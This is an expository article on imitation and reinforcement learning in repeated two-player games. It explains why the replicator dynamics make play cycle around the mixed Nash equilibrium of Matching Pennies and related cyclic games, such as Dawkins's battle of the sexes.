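# Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Two-Player Games: Why Play Cycles Around Nash Equilibrium

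## Two-player games and what a boundedly rational player knows

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what a person gets depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced around 1950. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This definition doesn't explain how players would reach an equilibrium. Researchers who study learning in games approach that question by assuming that people play the same game repeatedly and change their behaviour by some simple rule, without working out the equilibrium in advance.

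In Matching Pennies, players who learn from experience can fail to settle at the Nash equilibrium. Two players each show a coin, heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match and player 2 wins if they differ; the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. At the equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. Now suppose two players play repeatedly without calculating, and each gradually does more of whatever has worked, either by repeating their own successes or by copying those of others in the same position. In the basic models, their behaviour cycles around the equilibrium instead of settling there. When player 1 favours heads, player 2 shifts towards tails, which pushes player 1 towards tails, which brings player 2 back to heads. Whether the cycles widen, shrink or become irregular depends on how the players learn, and whether real people follow them has to be tested in experiments.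 The problem also arises in other games. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), a survey of the mathematics, includes a general result that every reasonable process of adaptation fails to reach a Nash equilibrium in some game.

### The game and its equilibrium

Matching Pennies is a bimatrix game, a game between two players with finitely many strategies each, described by one payoff table per player. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* uses the same setup for any number of players, with a finite set of "pure" strategies for each player and definite payments for every combination of strategies. The table below combines the two payoff tables for Matching Pennies, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

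| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A player may also choose at random, using a mixed strategy that assigns a probability to each pure strategy. In Matching Pennies, one number is enough to describe each player's mixed strategy. Let x be the probability that player 1 shows heads and y the probability that player 2 does. The pair (x, y) is the state of play. Player 1 wins when both show heads or both show tails, so player 1's expected payoff is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y), and player 2's is 1 minus this.

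A strategy is a best reply to the opponent's strategy if no other strategy would earn more against it. At a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The equilibrium is strict if each strategy is the only best reply, so that a player who changed strategy alone would earn less. It is mixed if players randomise, and interior if every pure strategy has positive probability.

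The only equilibrium of Matching Pennies is (1/2, 1/2), where each player wins half the time. Heads earns player 1 an expected y and tails earns 1 − y, so player 1 prefers heads when y is above one half and tails when it is below. For player 2, heads earns 1 − x and tails earns x, so player 2 prefers heads when x is below one half and tails when it is above. If player 1 always showed heads, player 2 would always show tails, and player 1 would want to switch. Always showing tails fails in the same way. Player 1 must therefore randomise in equilibrium, which is optimal only if heads and tails earn the same, and that requires y = 1/2. Player 2 is then randomising too, which by the same reasoning requires x = 1/2.

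Player 1 loses nothing by deviating from this equilibrium, because every strategy earns exactly one half against an opponent who shows heads exactly half the time. The same holds for mixed equilibria generally, since a player who mixes must earn the same from every strategy in the mix. A strict equilibrium is therefore always pure. In the Nobel seminar published as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), John Harsanyi noted that a player at a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many other best replies, which makes such equilibria potentially unstable.

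Suppose player 1 drifts to x = 0.6 while y stays at 0.5. Player 1 loses nothing by this and has no reason to go back. But player 2 now earns 0.6 from tails and 0.4 from heads, and begins to favour tails. Once y falls below one half, player 1 does better with tails, so x starts to fall. It keeps falling after it passes one half because y is still below one half. Each player's incentive depends on the other's position, so the correction always overshoots. This is a rough account of the mechanism. Showing that the path closes requires the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average.

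### What a player sees

Posch (1994) objects in *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm* that players could reason their way to one half only if they knew everyone's possible actions and preferences, and other people's preferences may not be public. Even that knowledge is not enough, because players can all be rational, and all know that they are, without expecting the same equilibrium (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009, *Learning and Equilibrium*). These objections don't count against equilibrium as a standard for very rational players. In the discussion under the online essay *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, one participant argues that we can learn little from the failures of simple learners about what ideal reasoners would or should do.

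Simple learners are "boundedly rational", a loose term that we can make exact by listing what a player observes between rounds. These observations limit the rules the player can follow.

The least informed player sees only the action they just took and the payoff it gave. Posch's players, for example, know neither player's payoff table and learn by trial and error. The natural rule for them is reinforcement, which means taking an action more often if it gave a good payoff. A reinforcement learner does not even need to know there is an opponent. Fudenberg and Levine add that the same behaviour could come from people who have more information and ignore it.

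An imitator also observes the actions and payoffs of other people *in the same role*. In Schlag's *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, each person observes the performance of one other person between choices. The role matters in Matching Pennies, because a player 1 who copied a successful player 2 would be copying someone with the opposite aim. Imitators still need no payoff table and no theory of the opponent. But as Jörgen Weibull noted in the same Nobel seminar, they can switch only to strategies that somebody is already using. If every player 1 shows heads, they will all keep showing heads even if tails would give them a higher payoff.

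Unlike the other two kinds of player, one who sees the opponent's past actions and knows their own payoff table can work out what an untried action would earn. Two rules use this ability. In fictitious play, a player counts how often the opponent has taken each action and plays whatever would pay best if the opponent were drawing at random with those frequencies. In best-response learning, a player switches to the best reply to what the opponent is doing now. If player 1 has seen seven heads in ten rounds, they expect 0.7 from heads and 0.3 from tails, so under fictitious play they show heads. This reasoning is sound if the opponent's habits are fixed. When both players use the rule, their habits change, and as Fudenberg and Levine say, both then have the wrong model of the world.

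None of these players knows the *opponent's* payoffs. A learning rule is called uncoupled when a player's adjustment does not depend on those payoffs. Fudenberg and Levine report a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that deterministic, stationary uncoupled rules in continuous time cannot guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game. Better information about the past therefore does not ensure convergence in general, though it can in a particular game. Fudenberg and Levine note that in Matching Pennies, a version of fictitious play with some randomness in the choices can settle at the mixed equilibrium.

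There is some evidence that the information matters to people as well. In *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, Mookherjee and Sopher (1994) had two groups of ten pairs play the game repeatedly, and only one group could see the opponent's past choices and payoffs. The uninformed players' choices seemed to depend on how their earlier choices had turned out, roughly as in reinforcement learning. The informed players came considerably closer to choosing independently from round to round. The experiment had only twenty pairs, and because it showed choices and payoffs together, it can't separate their effects. McCabe's *An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games* suggests that the choices made the difference. In a three-person version of the game, seeing everyone's past play was enough for average play to fit the equilibrium, without full knowledge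 of the payoffs.

A common objection to all models that cycle is that people would notice the cycle and exploit it. Posch takes this seriously but notes that cycles do occur in human affairs, citing the "pig cycle", the recurring rise and fall in the pig trade. The strength of the objection surely depends on what the players see. A player with a full record of the opponent's moves might well spot a drift towards tails, but one who sees only wins and losses has much less information.

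### Two senses of "repeated"

In most textbooks, players in a repeated game plan ahead over the whole sequence of rounds. They may cooperate now to gain in later rounds, or follow a "grim trigger" strategy, cooperating until the opponent defects and then punishing forever. A learner also plays many rounds, but uses the past only to choose better in the current round and does not try to influence the opponent's later play.

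This short-sightedness makes sense in a large population. Fudenberg and Levine describe a setting with many people in each role, who meet at random and anonymously. A player is unlikely to meet the same opponent again for a long time, or even to meet anyone who has met someone that opponent has played, so giving up payoff now to influence that opponent is not worthwhile.

When the same two people play each other every round, short-sightedness is an assumption. Experimenters can make it more plausible by limiting what players know. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) wanted to study one-round equilibria using repeated play, so they hid the other players' actions and payoffs, which makes strategies like grim trigger hard to carry out. The assumption is also more plausible in Matching Pennies because there are no gains from cooperation for threats to protect. The two payoffs always add up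 to 1, and either player can secure one half on average by tossing the coin.

A player can still gain by outwitting a learner. Fudenberg and Levine point out that for any deterministic rule for playing Matching Pennies, one can easily construct an opposing rule that beats it in every round. The theory of cycling covers learners who face other learners, but not a learner whose opponent has figured out the rule.

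### Shares of a population or habits of a person

So far x has been the probability that one person shows heads, but it can also be the share of a population that does. Suppose 60 per cent of a large population of player 1s always show heads and 40 per cent always show tails, and there is a similar population of player 2s. Nobody randomises, but a player 2 who meets a random player 1 faces heads with probability 0.6, exactly as if one opponent were mixing. Weibull calls a population state "formally identical" to a profile of mixed strategies, and the payoffs are the same.

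Nash himself had this reading in mind. His dissertation, which Weibull quotes at length, contains a "mass-action" interpretation of equilibrium in which the participants need not know the structure of the game or do any complex reasoning. They only gather experience of how well the various strategies do. Nash argued that they would end up using only the strategies with the highest payoffs, and that the shares would therefore form an equilibrium. His conclusion follows if, as he assumed, there is "a stable average frequency" with which each population uses each strategy. That assumption is in doubt in Matching Pennies, because the frequencies to which people are adjusting are themselves moving.

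The two readings lead to the same mathematics. In a large population, the luck of individual encounters averages out, so the shares move along a nearly smooth path that a differential equation can describe. With two individuals, chance affects every round and the probabilities jump about, but one can calculate the expected motion, the average direction in which the process moves from a given state. Borgers and Sarin (1997) showed in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* that a simple model of individual reinforcement approaches the replicator equation, originally an equation about populations, in a continuous-time limit. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit* (2020) matches one population and its frequencies of types to one agent and its frequencies of actions.

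Imitation fits the population reading, since there has to be somebody to copy, and reinforcement fits the individual one.

### What it means for play to converge

Learning can "converge" in more than one sense. In the strongest sense, the state itself converges, meaning that x and y approach fixed values and stay near them. If those values are 1/2 and 1/2 in Matching Pennies, the players have fully learned the equilibrium.

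A weaker claim is that the state's time average, its average over all play so far, converges. Under the replicator equation in Matching Pennies, the time average converges to (1/2, 1/2) while the state keeps cycling forever, so the totals alone look like equilibrium play. The average can fail to converge if the learner's adjustments shrink with experience. Posch does not expect it to converge in that case, because each cycle takes so much longer than the one before.

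Players' average play can approach an equilibrium while their payoffs stay well below the equilibrium level, as in an example that Fudenberg and Levine take from earlier work by Fudenberg and David Kreps. Two players choose A or B, and each earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they are the same. Both use fictitious play, and both begin as if they had already seen the opponent choose A once and B about 1.41 times (the square root of 2, which prevents ties). Each thinks B more likely, so both choose A. Now A has the larger count, so both choose B. Then both choose A again, and they keep alternating forever. Each player's frequencies approach one half, which is the mixed equilibrium of this game. At that equilibrium each would earn one half per round on average, but here both earn 0 in every round because their choices always match.

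Finally, the state can settle at a pure profile that is not an equilibrium. Every pure profile of Matching Pennies has a loser who would gain by switching, but a player who learns only from experience can fail to switch. If a reinforcement learner's probability of heads reaches 1, it never plays tails again and so gets no payoff from tails to reinforce. Fudenberg and Levine report that Borgers and Sarin's model eventually ends up at a pure profile in Matching Pennies when the size of the adjustments does not shrink, although the replicator equation that approximates it over any finite stretch never does. Imitators can get stuck in the same place. If every player 1 and every player 2 shows heads, all the player 2s lose every round, and they have no player 2 showing tails to copy.

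## Imitation rules and the replicator equation

A player has just used strategy i and sees that someone in the same role used strategy j. An imitation rule gives the probability that the player switches to j, given the payoffs both earned. Schlag starts from a wider class of rules, which can put probability on any strategy, and calls a rule imitative if it never puts probability on a strategy that neither person has just used. "Never switch", "always switch" and "switch if the other person earned more" are all imitative. Players remember nothing from earlier rounds.

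### From one encounter to a population

Take a large population of people in one role, and let xᵢ be the share who use strategy i. From time to time someone reviews their strategy and looks at one other person at random. Rieder (2009), in *Evolutionary Games and Imitation Dynamics*, derives the change in the shares by following the traffic between each pair of strategies. The chance that the reviewer uses i and the other person uses j is xᵢxⱼ. Let fᵢⱼ be the rate at which such a reviewer switches to j. In a short time Δt, a share xᵢxⱼfᵢⱼΔt of the population then moves from i to j. The reverse encounter, in which a user of j looks at a user of i, is equally common, and it moves xᵢxⱼfⱼᵢΔt the other way. Adding up strategy i's net gains from all the other strategies and dividing by Δt gives

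dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ (fⱼᵢ − fᵢⱼ).

Now suppose that people switch only to a strategy that pays more, at a rate equal to the gain. Write uᵢ for the average payoff of strategy i. If i pays 0.7 and j pays 0.4, then fⱼᵢ is 0.3 and fᵢⱼ is zero, so the bracket is 0.3. With the payoffs swapped it is −0.3. In both cases the bracket equals uᵢ − uⱼ. Because the shares add up to 1, the sum of xⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ) over all j is uᵢ minus the population's average payoff, ū. The result is the replicator equation:

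dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū).

If people switch at a rate that is a fixed multiple of the gain, the right-hand side is multiplied by the same number, which changes only the speed. Biologists use this equation to describe reproduction, where payoff is the number of offspring and each child inherits its parent's strategy. The derivation above involves no births or deaths, only people switching strategies.

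A bimatrix game needs one population for each role, and each population's payoffs depend on what the other is doing. Let A be player 1's payoff table and B player 2's, both with a row for each strategy of player 1 and a column for each strategy of player 2. The two-population form, as Hofbauer and Sigmund write it, is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(Bᵀx)ⱼ − x·By].

Here (Ay)ᵢ is what strategy i earns player 1 on average against the current mix y, and x·Ay is the average over all player 1s. The second line has the same terms for player 2. With two strategies each, one number per role is enough, and the equation reduces to x(1 − x) times the advantage of the first strategy over the second. In Matching Pennies the advantage of heads is 2y − 1 for player 1 and 1 − 2x for player 2, so

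dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

If 60 per cent of player 1s show heads and player 2s are evenly split, dx/dt is zero and dy/dt is 0.25 × (−0.2) = −0.05. The share of player 2s showing heads begins to fall, while the share of player 1s showing heads is momentarily constant. The solutions of these equations cycle. The factor x(1 − x) reflects how often people meet someone who does something different. If 99 per cent of a population shows heads, hardly anyone sees tails, so change is slow however large the advantage of tails.

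The replicator equation treats the population as infinite. For finite populations, Zino, Como and Fagnani (2018), in *On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks*, cite a theorem of Thomas Kurtz. It shows that, over any fixed period, the probability that the actual shares differ from the equation's prediction by more than a given distance falls exponentially as the number of players grows. The theorem doesn't cover unlimited time, and in their model a finite population always ends up with everyone using one strategy, because a strategy can die out by chance. They prove that this takes an extremely long time in potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from switching. Matching Pennies has no such function, since its incentives run in a circle, so their proof doesn't show how long imitators would keep using both strategies there.

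### Between "imitate the better" and proportional imitation

Rieder treats switching in proportion to the gain as the a = 1 case of a family of rules in which the switching rate is the gain raised to a power a. As a falls towards zero, every positive gain raised to that power approaches 1, so the size of the gain matters less. In the limit, called "imitate the better", people copy anyone whose strategy does better, regardless of how much better.

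| Power a | Switching rate for a gain of 0.2 | Switching rate for a gain of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ("imitate the better") | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1 (proportional) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

In a two-by-two game, all these rules move the shares in the same direction from any given state, because the better strategy always gains, but they do so at different speeds. Under "imitate the better", the player 1s in Matching Pennies move towards heads at full speed when 51 per cent of player 2s show heads, and towards tails at full speed when 49 per cent do. Rieder proves that all these rules produce closed cycles in games of this kind.

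With three strategies, a strategy can also grow under one rule and shrink under the other. As Hofbauer and Sigmund note, a strategy grows under the replicator equation if it earns more than the mean payoff, and under "imitate the better" if it earns more than the median. Suppose 60 per cent of a population earn 0, 20 per cent earn 0.2 and 20 per cent earn 1. The mean is 0.24, so the middle strategy shrinks under proportional imitation. It grows under "imitate the better" because three times as many people earn less than 0.2 as earn more.

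Other rules also give the replicator equation. The switching rate can depend only on the reviewer's own payoff, so that people who earn little copy whomever they see, or only on the payoff of the person they see. As long as the dependence is linear, fⱼᵢ − fᵢⱼ is still proportional to uᵢ − uⱼ. A population could therefore follow the replicator equation even if people in it never compare two payoffs.

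### When players see only what somebody happened to earn

So far people have compared average payoffs, which nobody observes. A player 1 in Matching Pennies sees only whether someone won or lost the last round. Schlag finds the popular assumption that people know average payoffs hard to motivate, and points out that "imitate the better" would be the best possible rule if they did. When people compare realised payoffs instead, the rule can go badly wrong.

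Suppose a safe action always pays 0.5. A risky action pays 0.6 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so its mean payoff is 0.36. Of 1,000 people, half use each action. In every round, each person looks at one other person at random.

Under "imitate the better", about 250 of the safe players see a risky player. Around 150 of them see a payoff of 0.6, which beats their own 0.5, and switch. About 250 risky players see a safe player, and the roughly 100 who earned nothing switch. The risky action gains about 50 people, and the average payoff drops from 0.43 to 0.423. At every later state, a safe player who sees a risky player still switches with probability 0.6, and a risky player who sees a safe player switches with probability 0.4. The risky action therefore spreads until nearly everyone plays it, although it pays only 0.36 on average.

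Suppose instead that people switch with a probability equal to the gain they see. The same 150 safe players see a gain of 0.1, so 15 switch. The same 100 unlucky risky players see a gain of 0.5, so 50 switch. On net, 35 people move to the safe action, and the average payoff rises to about 0.435.

"Imitate the better" favours whichever action wins more often in a head-to-head comparison, so it has no general bias towards risk. If the safe action paid 0.3 and the gamble paid 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, "imitate the better" would drive people away from the gamble even though it has the higher mean, 0.4. Schlag uses a case of this kind.

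The proportional rule works because averages are linear. Someone who earned u and sees v switches with a probability proportional to v − u if this is positive, and in the reverse encounter the other person switches with a probability proportional to u − v if that is positive. The net movement toward the strategy that earned v is therefore proportional to v − u, whichever payoff is larger. Averaged over the random payoffs, v − u is the difference between the two mean payoffs. In the example, this is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14, or a net movement of 35 people when there are 250 encounters each way. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) uses a rule of this type, in which the switching probability is the gain divided by the largest possible payoff difference, to give an elementary proof that the shares follow the replicator equation as the population becomes infinite.

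Schlag (1998) goes further and argues that a player with so little information *should* use the proportional rule. The argument starts from the requirement that the player's expected payoff never fall from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions and whatever everyone is currently doing. Schlag calls rules that meet this requirement "improving". An improving rule must be imitative, because an action that neither the player nor the person they observed has just used might be the worst one available.

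It must also have a net movement proportional to the payoff difference. Compare an action that always pays u with a gamble that pays either less or more than u. The net movement can't be away from the gamble when its mean is above u, or towards it when its mean is below u. Since the net movement changes smoothly with the gamble's odds, it must be zero at the odds where the mean equals u. Those odds depend only on how far the two possible payoffs lie from u, so the net movement must be the same multiple of the payoff difference on both sides of u. Because u and the two payoffs were arbitrary, this multiple is the same for every pair of payoffs.

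A larger multiple gives a larger expected improvement, but probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the multiple can be at most one divided by the range of possible payoffs. This is why Schlag needs payoffs to lie in a known, bounded interval. Several rules reach the maximum. Under one, people switch with a probability equal to their shortfall from the highest possible payoff, whatever the other person earned. In the example, with payoffs between 0 and 1, safe players who see a risky player would then switch with probability 0.5, and risky players who see a safe one with probability 0.64. The net movement is again 0.14, but far more people switch. Of the rules that reach the maximum, the proportional rule involves the least switching and is the only one under which nobody copies a person who did worse.

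This argument depends mostly on the strict requirement that a rule bring improvement in *every* situation. Schlag shows that "imitate the better" does no harm when the actions have different means but the same random noise, so a player who knew this would have no reason to avoid it. Players with longer memories could also do better, and Schlag offers the proportional rule for them only as a benchmark. In *Which one should I imitate?*, Schlag (1996) derives a variant of the proportional rule for people who see two others instead of one.

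Schlag extends the argument to two populations playing each other, where each player faces something like a gamble whose odds depend on the other population's current mix of strategies. This adds another limit, because the improvement is relative to that mix, which also changes. In Matching Pennies the two payoffs always add up to 1, so the populations can't both become better off, even though each changes in a way that would raise its own payoff if the other stayed the same.

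In Matching Pennies, the choice between the two rules does not matter. Loginov (2019) proves in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* that "imitate the better" with realised payoffs gives the replicator equation, up to a change of speed, whenever the game has only two distinct payoffs. The proof is for a single population, but the same calculation works for two. A player 1 who shows tails switches to heads after losing and seeing a heads player win, which has probability y × y. The reverse switch has probability (1 − y)(1 − y). The difference is 2y − 1, as before.

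The agreement fails when prizes are unequal. Suppose player 1 gets 3 for a match on heads and 1 for a match on tails. Player 1 is then indifferent when a quarter of player 2s show heads, but under "imitate the better" the mix of player 1s stops changing only when about 38 per cent do. Loginov gives an example in which a strategy that earns 4 on average loses users to one that earns 3. The better strategy pays 10 to 40 per cent of its users and nothing to the other 60 per cent, who will copy anyone who earned more.

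### Payoff changes that make no difference

Each column of player 1's payoff table corresponds to one action of player 2. Adding the same constant to every entry in a column does not change the replicator equation, because the constant cancels when one strategy's payoff is subtracted from another's. Rieder proves this for two strategies. If every player 1 received 5 extra whenever the opponent showed heads, heads would still earn 2y − 1 more than tails. Average income at the equilibrium would rise from 0.5 to 3, but the path of play would stay the same. Likewise, a constant can be added to player 2's payoffs in any row of the joint table, since each row corresponds to one action of player 1.

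This makes it possible to reduce any two-by-two game to two numbers per player. For example, subtracting 1 from both of player 1's columns in Matching Pennies gives player 1 a payoff of 0 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. The replicator dynamics are the same in both games.

The result holds for average payoffs, but it holds only in part when players see realised ones instead. Under Schlag's rule the direction stays the same, but the bonus of 5 widens the range of payoffs from 1 to 6, so people switch at one sixth of the speed. Under "imitate the better", a bonus can also change the direction. If player 1 gets an extra 1 whenever player 2 shows heads in the game with prizes of 3 and 1, a quarter of player 2s still show heads in equilibrium, but the share at which the mix among player 1s stops changing rises from 38 per cent to one half.

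### Strategies that nobody uses

Every term in the replicator equation for strategy i contains the factor xᵢ, the share of players using that strategy. If this share is zero, it stays zero, since nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses. The other imitation rules have the same property. *Why Learning Doesnt Add Up*, which compares imitation with other ways of learning, therefore always starts its analysis with every strategy in use.

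In best-response learning, players can adopt a strategy that nobody is using, because they work out which strategy has the highest payoff. Hofbauer and Sigmund therefore call it innovative. Suppose 60 per cent of player 2s show heads, so that heads is better for player 1, but only 1 per cent of player 1s use it. Under proportional imitation, the share of player 1s using heads grows at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.002 per unit of time. If players review their strategies equally often but choose the best reply, the share grows at 0.99. If no player 1 uses heads, the share grows at 0 under imitation and 1 under best response.

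Mutation also brings back missing strategies, regardless of payoffs, because a few people change strategy at random, out of error or curiosity. In a two-strategy game this adds a term ε(1 − 2x) to the replicator equation, where ε is a small constant. When x is zero the term equals ε, so some people take up heads even if it earns less than tails. Whether they keep it then depends on imitation.

Real people probably aren't pure imitators. Schlag describes an experiment by M. Malawski with two populations and random matching, in which over 30 per cent of individuals switched to an action other than the one they had just observed. Malawski therefore rejected imitation. He and Schlag later reexamined the data and found that the difference between a player's own payoff and the observed one influenced switching. This fits a mixture of imitation and trying other actions, but the evidence is weak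 because the reanalysis was informal.

### Whom does a lone player imitate?

The derivation assumes a large population, but many repeated games have only two players. If the same two people play Matching Pennies every day, neither has anyone else in the same role to copy.

A player can sensibly copy the opponent in a symmetric game, where both players have the same actions and the same payoff table. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) show that in many such games hardly any rule can beat "imitate the best". Copying the opponent does not help in Matching Pennies, where the two players have opposite aims.

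One answer is to change the setting. In Schlag's version, many people play each role and are paired at random across roles every round. Between rounds, each person observes someone in their own role. A seller haggles with buyers, for example, but learns from how other sellers have done. The derivation then applies unchanged, and Schlag shows that a large population in each role follows a discrete-time replicator equation. This answer works for markets and for laboratory groups in which people can see others in their role, but it does not apply to an isolated pair.

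The other answer is to keep the two players but have each copy their own past successes. In Posch's model, each player has an urn with balls for each of two actions. The player draws a ball at random, takes that action and then adds as many balls of the same kind as the payoff. Suppose a win pays 2 and a loss pays 1, and the urn holds three balls for heads and two for tails. After a win with heads, the chance of heads rises from 0.6 to 5/7, or about 0.71. After a loss with heads, it still rises, to 4/6, or about 0.67, because all payoffs in the model are positive. The balls correspond to the population, and payoffs determine how fast each kind multiplies. On average, the chances move in the direction the replicator equation gives for the game, as they do under other forms of reinforcement.

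Drawing from an urn is a looser kind of copying than imitation within a population. An imitator compares two payoffs from the same round, earned against the same population of opponents. The urn player does not make this comparison, and many of the balls were added after successes against an opponent whose play has since changed. For two individual players, the replicator equation also gives only the expected change in their choice probabilities.

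## Closed cycles in two-by-two games

When each player has two strategies, the replicator equation moves a point (x, y) within a square. Leaving payoff ties aside, the point either approaches one particular corner, approaches one of two opposite corners depending on where it starts, or circles forever.

### Which games cycle

Four numbers decide which of these happens. Player 1 gains a by choosing the first strategy instead of the second when player 2 chooses the first, and loses b by the same choice when player 2 chooses the second. Player 2 loses c by choosing the first strategy when player 1 chooses the first, and gains d when player 1 chooses the second. The replicator equation is then

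dx/dt = x(1 − x)[ay − b(1 − y)]

dy/dt = y(1 − y)[d(1 − x) − cx].

In Matching Pennies all four numbers equal 1. In other games some are negative, so a "gain" is really a loss or a "loss" is really a gain.

Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, classify these games by the direction of movement along the four edges of the square. On each edge, one player keeps to a pure strategy while the other moves towards the better reply, and the sign of one of the four numbers gives the direction. With two possible directions on each edge, there are sixteen patterns.

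In twelve of them, at least one player has a dominant strategy, one that is better whatever the opponent does. For example, if a is positive and b is negative, the bracket in the first equation is positive for every y, so x rises towards 1 and player 2 ends up playing the best reply to player 1's dominant strategy. Play settles at a strict equilibrium in one corner.

Play follows one of two patterns in games where both players want to match each other or both want to differ. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag yields 5 if the other hunter does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always yields 3. If the other side hunts stag with frequency y, stag has an advantage of 5y − 3, so it is better when y is above 0.6. It is a strict equilibrium for everyone to hunt stag, and another for everyone to hunt hare. The mixed equilibrium at (0.6, 0.6) is a saddle, a rest point that a few paths approach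 and all others move away from. If both populations start with 65 per cent hunting stag, they end up all hunting stag, and if both start with 55 per cent, they end up all hunting hare.

In the last two patterns, the cyclic games, all four numbers have the same sign. At every corner, as in Matching Pennies, one player gains by switching, so no corner is an equilibrium. If the eight payoffs were independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the sixteen patterns would be equally likely, and one game in eight would be cyclic.

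The edges show which way the state turns. They do not show whether it spirals inwards, spirals outwards or returns to where it started.

### The constant of motion

To settle this, divide one equation by the other, which removes time, and collect the terms in x on one side and those in y on the other:

[d/x − c/(1 − x)] dx = [a/(1 − y) − b/y] dy.

Integrating both sides shows that

H = d ln x + c ln(1 − x) + b ln y + a ln(1 − y)

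keeps its value along every path. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, obtains it by the same separation of variables and notes that the equations resemble the classical Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and their prey.

In a cyclic game we can take all four numbers to be positive, since reversing all the signs only reverses the direction of travel. The part of H that depends on x rises until x = d/(c + d) and then falls, and it drops without limit towards both ends. The part that depends on y does the same around y = b/(a + b). These two values are the mixed equilibrium, so H has a single peak there, and the points at any lower value of H form a closed loop around it, like a contour line around a hilltop. H is constant along each path, so a path that starts away from the equilibrium stays on one loop. The state cannot stop or turn back on the loop, because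 the equilibrium is the only interior rest point. It therefore returns to its starting point after a finite time and repeats the loop.

The formula also holds in the Stag Hunt, but there the signs differ and the surface is saddle-shaped, with contours that lead towards the corners. In larger games a constant of this kind exists only in special cases, such as zero-sum games, although the more general property of volume preservation still holds.

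The mixed equilibrium of a cyclic game is stable only in the weak sense that a path starting nearby stays nearby but does not converge to it. A small disturbance moves the state to a neighbouring cycle, where it stays until the next disturbance.

### The battle of the sexes

Biologists encountered these cycles in a game that Richard Dawkins described in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Males are either faithful or philanderers, and females are either fast or coy. Coy females insist on a long courtship. *The "Battle of the Sexes"* (Maynard Smith and Hofbauer, 1986) gives Dawkins's payoffs. Each parent gains 15 from a child, raising it reduces the parents' combined payoff by 20, and the long courtship reduces each partner's payoff by 3. A philanderer deserts a fast female, who then bears the full reduction of 20 herself, and he does not mate with a coy one.

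| | Fast female | Coy female |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful male** | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Philanderer** | 15, −5 | 0, 0 |

The male's payoff comes first in each cell. When most females are coy, faithful males do better. When most males are faithful, fast females do better because they lose nothing to courtship. Philanderers then spread among the fast females, so coy females do better again. At the mixed equilibrium, five eighths of the males are faithful and one sixth of the females are fast.

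In 1981 Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund wrote down the replicator equation for this game, with males and females as separate populations, and found that x⁵(1 − x)³y²(1 − y)¹⁰ is a constant of motion, where x is the share of faithful males and y the share of fast females. In this model the shares therefore cycle forever, and neither sex gains a lasting advantage.

Whether the game cycles depends on the cost of raising a child. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues treat the payoffs as variables, and with Dawkins's other numbers their model cycles when this cost is between 15 and 24. If the cost were 14, a deserted female would still gain, so being fast would be dominant and the males would all become philanderers. If it were 25, a faithful male would lose by courting a coy female, so philandering would be dominant, the females would all become coy, and there would be no children.

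Cressman and Křivan (2020) object to the biological assumption that all encounters take the same amount of time. In Dawkins's story, a philanderer goes straight off to find another mate while the deserted female stays with the young. The objection is about whether these payoffs describe real animals and does not affect the mathematics of cyclic games.

Another difficulty, raised by Maynard Smith and Hofbauer, is that the replicator equation treats the animals as if they reproduced asexually. In their model, both sexes carry and pass on two genes, one for male behaviour and one for female behaviour. With weak selection and symmetric payoffs, paths from different starting points approach a single limit cycle. In the coordinates of Matching Pennies, this limit cycle lies close to the closed cycle through (0.84, 0.5). A small change to the model can therefore replace the family of closed cycles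 with a single limit cycle.

### Matching Pennies in numbers

In Matching Pennies, where all four numbers equal 1, the constant of motion is equivalent to the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y). If 80 per cent of player 1s show heads and player 2s are evenly split, the product is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04. Because the product stays constant, y(1 − y) must be 0.16 when x next reaches one half, so y is 0.2.

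| State (x, y) | Rate of change of x | Rate of change of y | Player 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.50) | 0 | −0.15 | 0.5 |
| (0.72, 0.28) | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.4 |
| (0.50, 0.20) | −0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.28, 0.28) | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| (0.20, 0.50) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| (0.28, 0.72) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| (0.50, 0.80) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.72, 0.72) | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.6 |

Player 1's payoff falls and rises twice in each cycle. It is lowest at (0.72, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.72), when the two populations favor opposite actions.

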